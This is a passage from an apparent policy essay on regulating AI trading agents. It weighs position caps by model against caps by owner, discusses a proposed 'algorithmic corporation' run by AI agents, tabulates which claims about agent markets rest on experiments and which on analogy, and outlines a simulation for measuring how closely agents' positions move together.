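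Counting positions by model would catch correlations that counting by owner misses, but it would be a bad basis for a hard cap. A farmer's agent might be unable to hedge because other people using the same model had already used up the limit. The model's developer would be responsible for positions it did not choose and often cannot see. Owners could also switch to a different model that behaves much the same. It would be better to require exchanges to report how much of a market runs on each model, without capping it. Supervisors could then see concentration that no single owner is responsible for.

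Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, that humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold money and computing power, and every valid action would carry its digital certificate. The agents in charge would have reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals, since others might waste the assets. Badly managed A-corps would run out of money and computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave as coherent actors that respond to legal penalties.

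A-corps would give a regulator an entity to cap, but one person could own ten of them, so the regulator would still have to add up holdings by owner. A low cap would also weaken the proposal's main source of discipline, because a penalty deters an A-corp only if the A-corp has something to lose. If an A-corp can own at most $10,000, a court cannot take more than that from it, even if the A-corp does $1 million of damage. The regulator would have to make the owner liable for the rest or require insurance. The prediction that A-corps will organize themselves well remains a theory about incentives.

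### What has been tested on agents

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Separate algorithms can keep profits above the competitive level without agreeing | Simulated market with simple learning algorithms |
| The choice of model affects how a whole population cooperates | Experiment with three language models |
| A malicious input can spread through many agents | Simulated networks of agents |
| Ten small positions vary less than one large one only if the agents differ | Arithmetic, with an assumed correlation |
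| Agents on the same model will rush into the same trades | Inference from shared design, and analogy with the 2010 flash crash |
| A cap would stop one agent from cornering a market | Analogy with futures markets |
| A cap on each agent would make a market of agents safer | Analogy with position limits |

The claim about corners is stronger than the broader claim about safety. It depends on supply rather than the trader's psychology, so it should hold for software as well as for people, provided the cap covers everything the agent's owner holds. The claim about safety depends on how similar the agents are, which we can't learn from the futures cases.

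Researchers could measure this by running the same simulated market with one agent that can hold 100 units, with ten copies of it that can hold 10 each, and with ten agents built on different models. They would give the agents the same news each time and record their positions. If the ten copies' total position had a standard deviation of 60, the correlation would be about 0.29 by the formula above.

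They would also need to repeat the test in a simulated crisis, with losses large enough to force some agents to sell. Agents that seem independent in calm markets may move together in a crisis, as commodity funds did in 2008. A cap based on correlations from calm markets would then be too loose when it was most needed.
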